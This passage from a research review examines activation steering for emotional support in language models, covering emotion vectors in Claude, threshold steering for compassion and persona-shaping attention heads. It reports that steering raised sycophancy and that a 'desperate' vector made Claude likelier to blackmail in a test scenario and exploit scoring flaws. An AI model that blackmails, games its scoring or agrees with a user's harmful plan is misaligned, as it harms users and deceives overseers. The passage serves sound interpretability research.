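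The remaining evidence is that the vector strongly raised positive sentiment in the tests of different steering strengths and may have improved single replies. General warmth could produce both effects, and the averaging argument predicts that a mean over many supportive replies would capture general warmth. In that case warmth would be linear, but we still wouldn't know whether support is.

To separate support from general positivity, researchers could build a second vector from positive and negative reviews, scale it to the same length and add it at the same layer and tokens. They would test both vectors on messages with bad news, good news and practical arrangements. General positivity should make all the replies more positive, whereas support should make replies to good news more positive and replies to bad news gentler, and perhaps sadder, while leaving replies about arrangements nearly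 unchanged. The most telling result would be a reply to bad news that raters find more supportive but a classifier scores as less positive, because a vector that carries only positivity should not regularly produce such replies.

A second step would be to remove the support vector's component along the positivity vector and steer with the remainder. If raters still preferred the steered replies when the message contained bad news, the support vector would contain something beyond positivity. Another control would be to shuffle the supportive and dismissive labels before computing the vector.

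The test messages should also include some in which the user is wrong. Sun and colleagues found that steering along their directions for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal changed how readily a model flattered or agreed with the user (sycophancy). Someone who plans to stop taking prescribed medicine may prefer an agreeable reply to one that expresses concern. A rise in perceived warmth would hide this kind of harmful agreement unless raters separately judged whether the reply was good for the person.

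### Emotion concepts in Claude

A 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic suggests that a model may contain some of the information needed for emotional support. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions. According to the summary in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they computed each emotion's vector by subtracting the model's average activation on stories about the other emotions from its average on stories about that emotion. This resembles mean-centring, with the stories about other emotions serving as the general text.

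*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Claude represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. A supportive reply depends on both, since the user may be frightened while the assistant should be calm. A single direction from negative to positive can't describe that combination. If the two representations are separate, steering could in principle make the assistant's tone warmer without weakening the model's representation of the user's fear.

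A steering vector made from supportive replies could also shift the model's representation of the user's emotion along with the assistant's own, particularly if researchers add it to the tokens of the user's message. The model might then respond as though the user were already feeling better, an error that a sentiment score would not detect. Researchers could test for this shift by reading both representations before and after steering.

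Steering with these emotion vectors changed Claude's behaviour as well as its tone. *Do bots feel bad?* notes that strengthening the "loving" vector increased sycophancy, while strengthening "desperate" made the model more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario and to exploit flaws in how tasks were scored. Sun and colleagues' result on valence is consistent with this. A supportive friend expresses love but also needs to be ready to disagree, and adding more love seems to weaken that readiness.

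It is less certain that the vectors represent emotions in particular. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method can't distinguish an emotion from the situations that usually accompany it. Stories about desperate people are also about people who have run out of options, and a vector for having no options left could produce the same behaviour. STAR partly avoids this problem because its supportive and dismissive seeds both respond to someone in difficulty. But the supportive replies differ from the dismissive ones in style as well as sympathy, so a similar problem remains.

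Vocabulary could also explain part of the evidence. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story procedure using static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every sentence. Averaging these vectors over a story was enough to identify its emotion, even on new topics and when the writer had to avoid naming the emotion. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest contains many words that usually occur near "desperate". Directions computed from the stories did better than the vectors for the emotion words alone, but the latter reproduced much of the result. The original stories are unavailable, so this tested the procedure rather than Claude.

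The paper did not examine why steering changes behaviour, and static word vectors can't explain it. But they do show that we can conclude little from recognising an emotion in a model's activations. The same is true of support, especially at layer 2, where a direction that separates supportive from dismissive texts may reflect little more than the words in them.

### Steering only where a reply looks dismissive

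In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to be dismissive through its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), then tried to make its responses compassionate again by steering. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is much larger than the model in STAR, and repeated the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B.

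The researchers took 50 emotionally difficult messages and had the model answer each one compassionately and dismissively. They trained a linear classifier on the average activation over each answer, then used its weights as the steering direction and its decision boundary as a threshold. An activation's projection, its position along the direction, shows which side of the boundary it is on. The first of two new methods moves every token below the threshold to a fixed target among the compassionate answers:

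amount added = target − projection

The second reflects the token across the threshold, as in a mirror:

amount added = 2 × strength × (threshold − projection)

Suppose the threshold is 0, the target is 2 and the strength is 1. For a clearly dismissive token at −1, the first method adds 3 and the second adds 2. For a borderline token at −0.1, the first adds 2.1 and the second adds 0.2. Neither method changes a token at 0.5 because, like the gates for toxicity, both act only on text that appears to lack the desired property.

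On 40 new messages, fixed steering and both threshold methods worked best at layer 29 of 80. At the settings the researchers selected, another language model, GPT-oss-120B, gave scores of about 71 to 78 out of 100 for compassion and about 87 to 95 for coherence. The scores for single replies may be somewhat too high because the researchers selected these settings from the results at many layers and strengths.

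The conversations lasted ten turns, with a second copy of the model playing someone in distress. All three methods restored compassion throughout the 40 conversations, but coherence gradually declined with the fixed vector and held up with the other two. The fixed vector also caused the most repetition, both of whole sentences and of four-word sequences from earlier turns, and the mirror method caused the least. Repetition was one of the failures in single replies in STAR, and these results suggest that a fixed vector can make it worse as a conversation goes on.

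These experiments make a stronger case than STAR does that one direction can control compassion. They compare steered and unsteered models under the same dismissive instruction, over longer conversations and in two model families. But their task is easier in one respect, because the model had already learned to be compassionate and steering only had to overcome an instruction to be dismissive. The models that Zeng and colleagues tested were already strongly empathetic without steering, so most assistants may be too. The experiments therefore don't show that steering could make a model more supportive than it ordinarily is.

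The messages were also all emotionally difficult, so more compassion was always the right change. The threshold depends on how dismissive the reply looks, regardless of whether the user needs comfort, so a plain answer to a recipe request could fall below it and receive unwanted sympathy. The general benchmarks are somewhat reassuring, since both threshold methods preserved performance on ordinary requests when steering for compassion. But steering Llama for honesty with the fixed-target method reduced performance, because many neutral tokens fell near or below the threshold. Whether a threshold leaves ordinary text unchanged therefore depends on where that text lies along the direction.

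The judge's compassion score also did not measure how closely each reply matched the problem. Ten turns of generous sympathy would score well even if the person had begun with a minor problem, such as a delayed parcel. Adding minor complaints, good news and practical questions to the test messages would show whether the threshold methods avoid the excessive warmth that appeared in STAR.

### Attention heads that shape style

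In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for where a model acquires a persona, using the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Their personas were evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing facts), humorous, passionate and chronically helpless. None of these is emotional support, though passion and sycophancy overlap with some of the ways support can go wrong.

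They computed a difference of means for each persona at every layer, separately for the attention and feed-forward outputs. In Llama, the direction in the residual stream changed sharply after the attention part of layer 14 and then stayed much the same to the end. In Qwen, this happened at layer 20 for most personas. They then measured how much each attention head contributed to the direction:

contribution of a head = persona difference in that head's output · persona difference in the whole attention output

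In each model, the same three heads contributed strongly to all six personas. When the researchers switched off these and other high-scoring heads in Qwen, instructions to adopt a persona had much less effect, which did not happen when they switched off random heads. Adding vectors only at the three heads also damaged the text less than adding one to the residual stream. Steering the heads gave the best trade-off between persona and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered both models and both strengthening and weakening a persona. For humour in Qwen, steering the heads could reach an average persona score of 60.7 with coherence of at least 80, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the feed-forward part.

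These results are hard to reconcile with STAR's choice of layer 2, unless the two studies located different things. STAR uses probes that vary what someone has just said to find the activations that affect the next word, whereas Izawa and colleagues vary the manner of the whole reply to find where that difference arises. Layer 2 may matter for processing the message, and layer 14 for determining the style of the reply. If so, STAR may work partly by changing how the model processes the message. Overwriting some of the message's content could produce the replies that were unrelated to the conversation.

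The shared heads also weaken the link that Chebrolu and colleagues draw between location and behaviour. Humour, malice and passion all pass through the same three heads, so finding where a trait acts does not show that the model has a separate mechanism for it. The traits can still have different directions within those heads. Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers in two larger models with different designs, so the neat arrangement in Llama may not be typical.

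They also found that common checks can miss serious damage. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test that many toxicity studies use to measure side effects, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. Perplexity did not reliably track the damage either. The tripled perplexity in STAR is a warning sign, but a smaller rise would not have shown that the replies still made sense.

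Researchers could use Izawa and colleagues' method to look for a support direction in the same attention heads. They would compute one vector at those heads and another at layer 2 from the same supportive and dismissive texts, scale the vectors to have equal effects on tone, and have people rate how well each reply suited its message. If the vector at the heads produced fewer invented events but just as much misplaced warmth, steering at layer 2 would explain the invented events, and using a fixed direction would explain the misplaced warmth.
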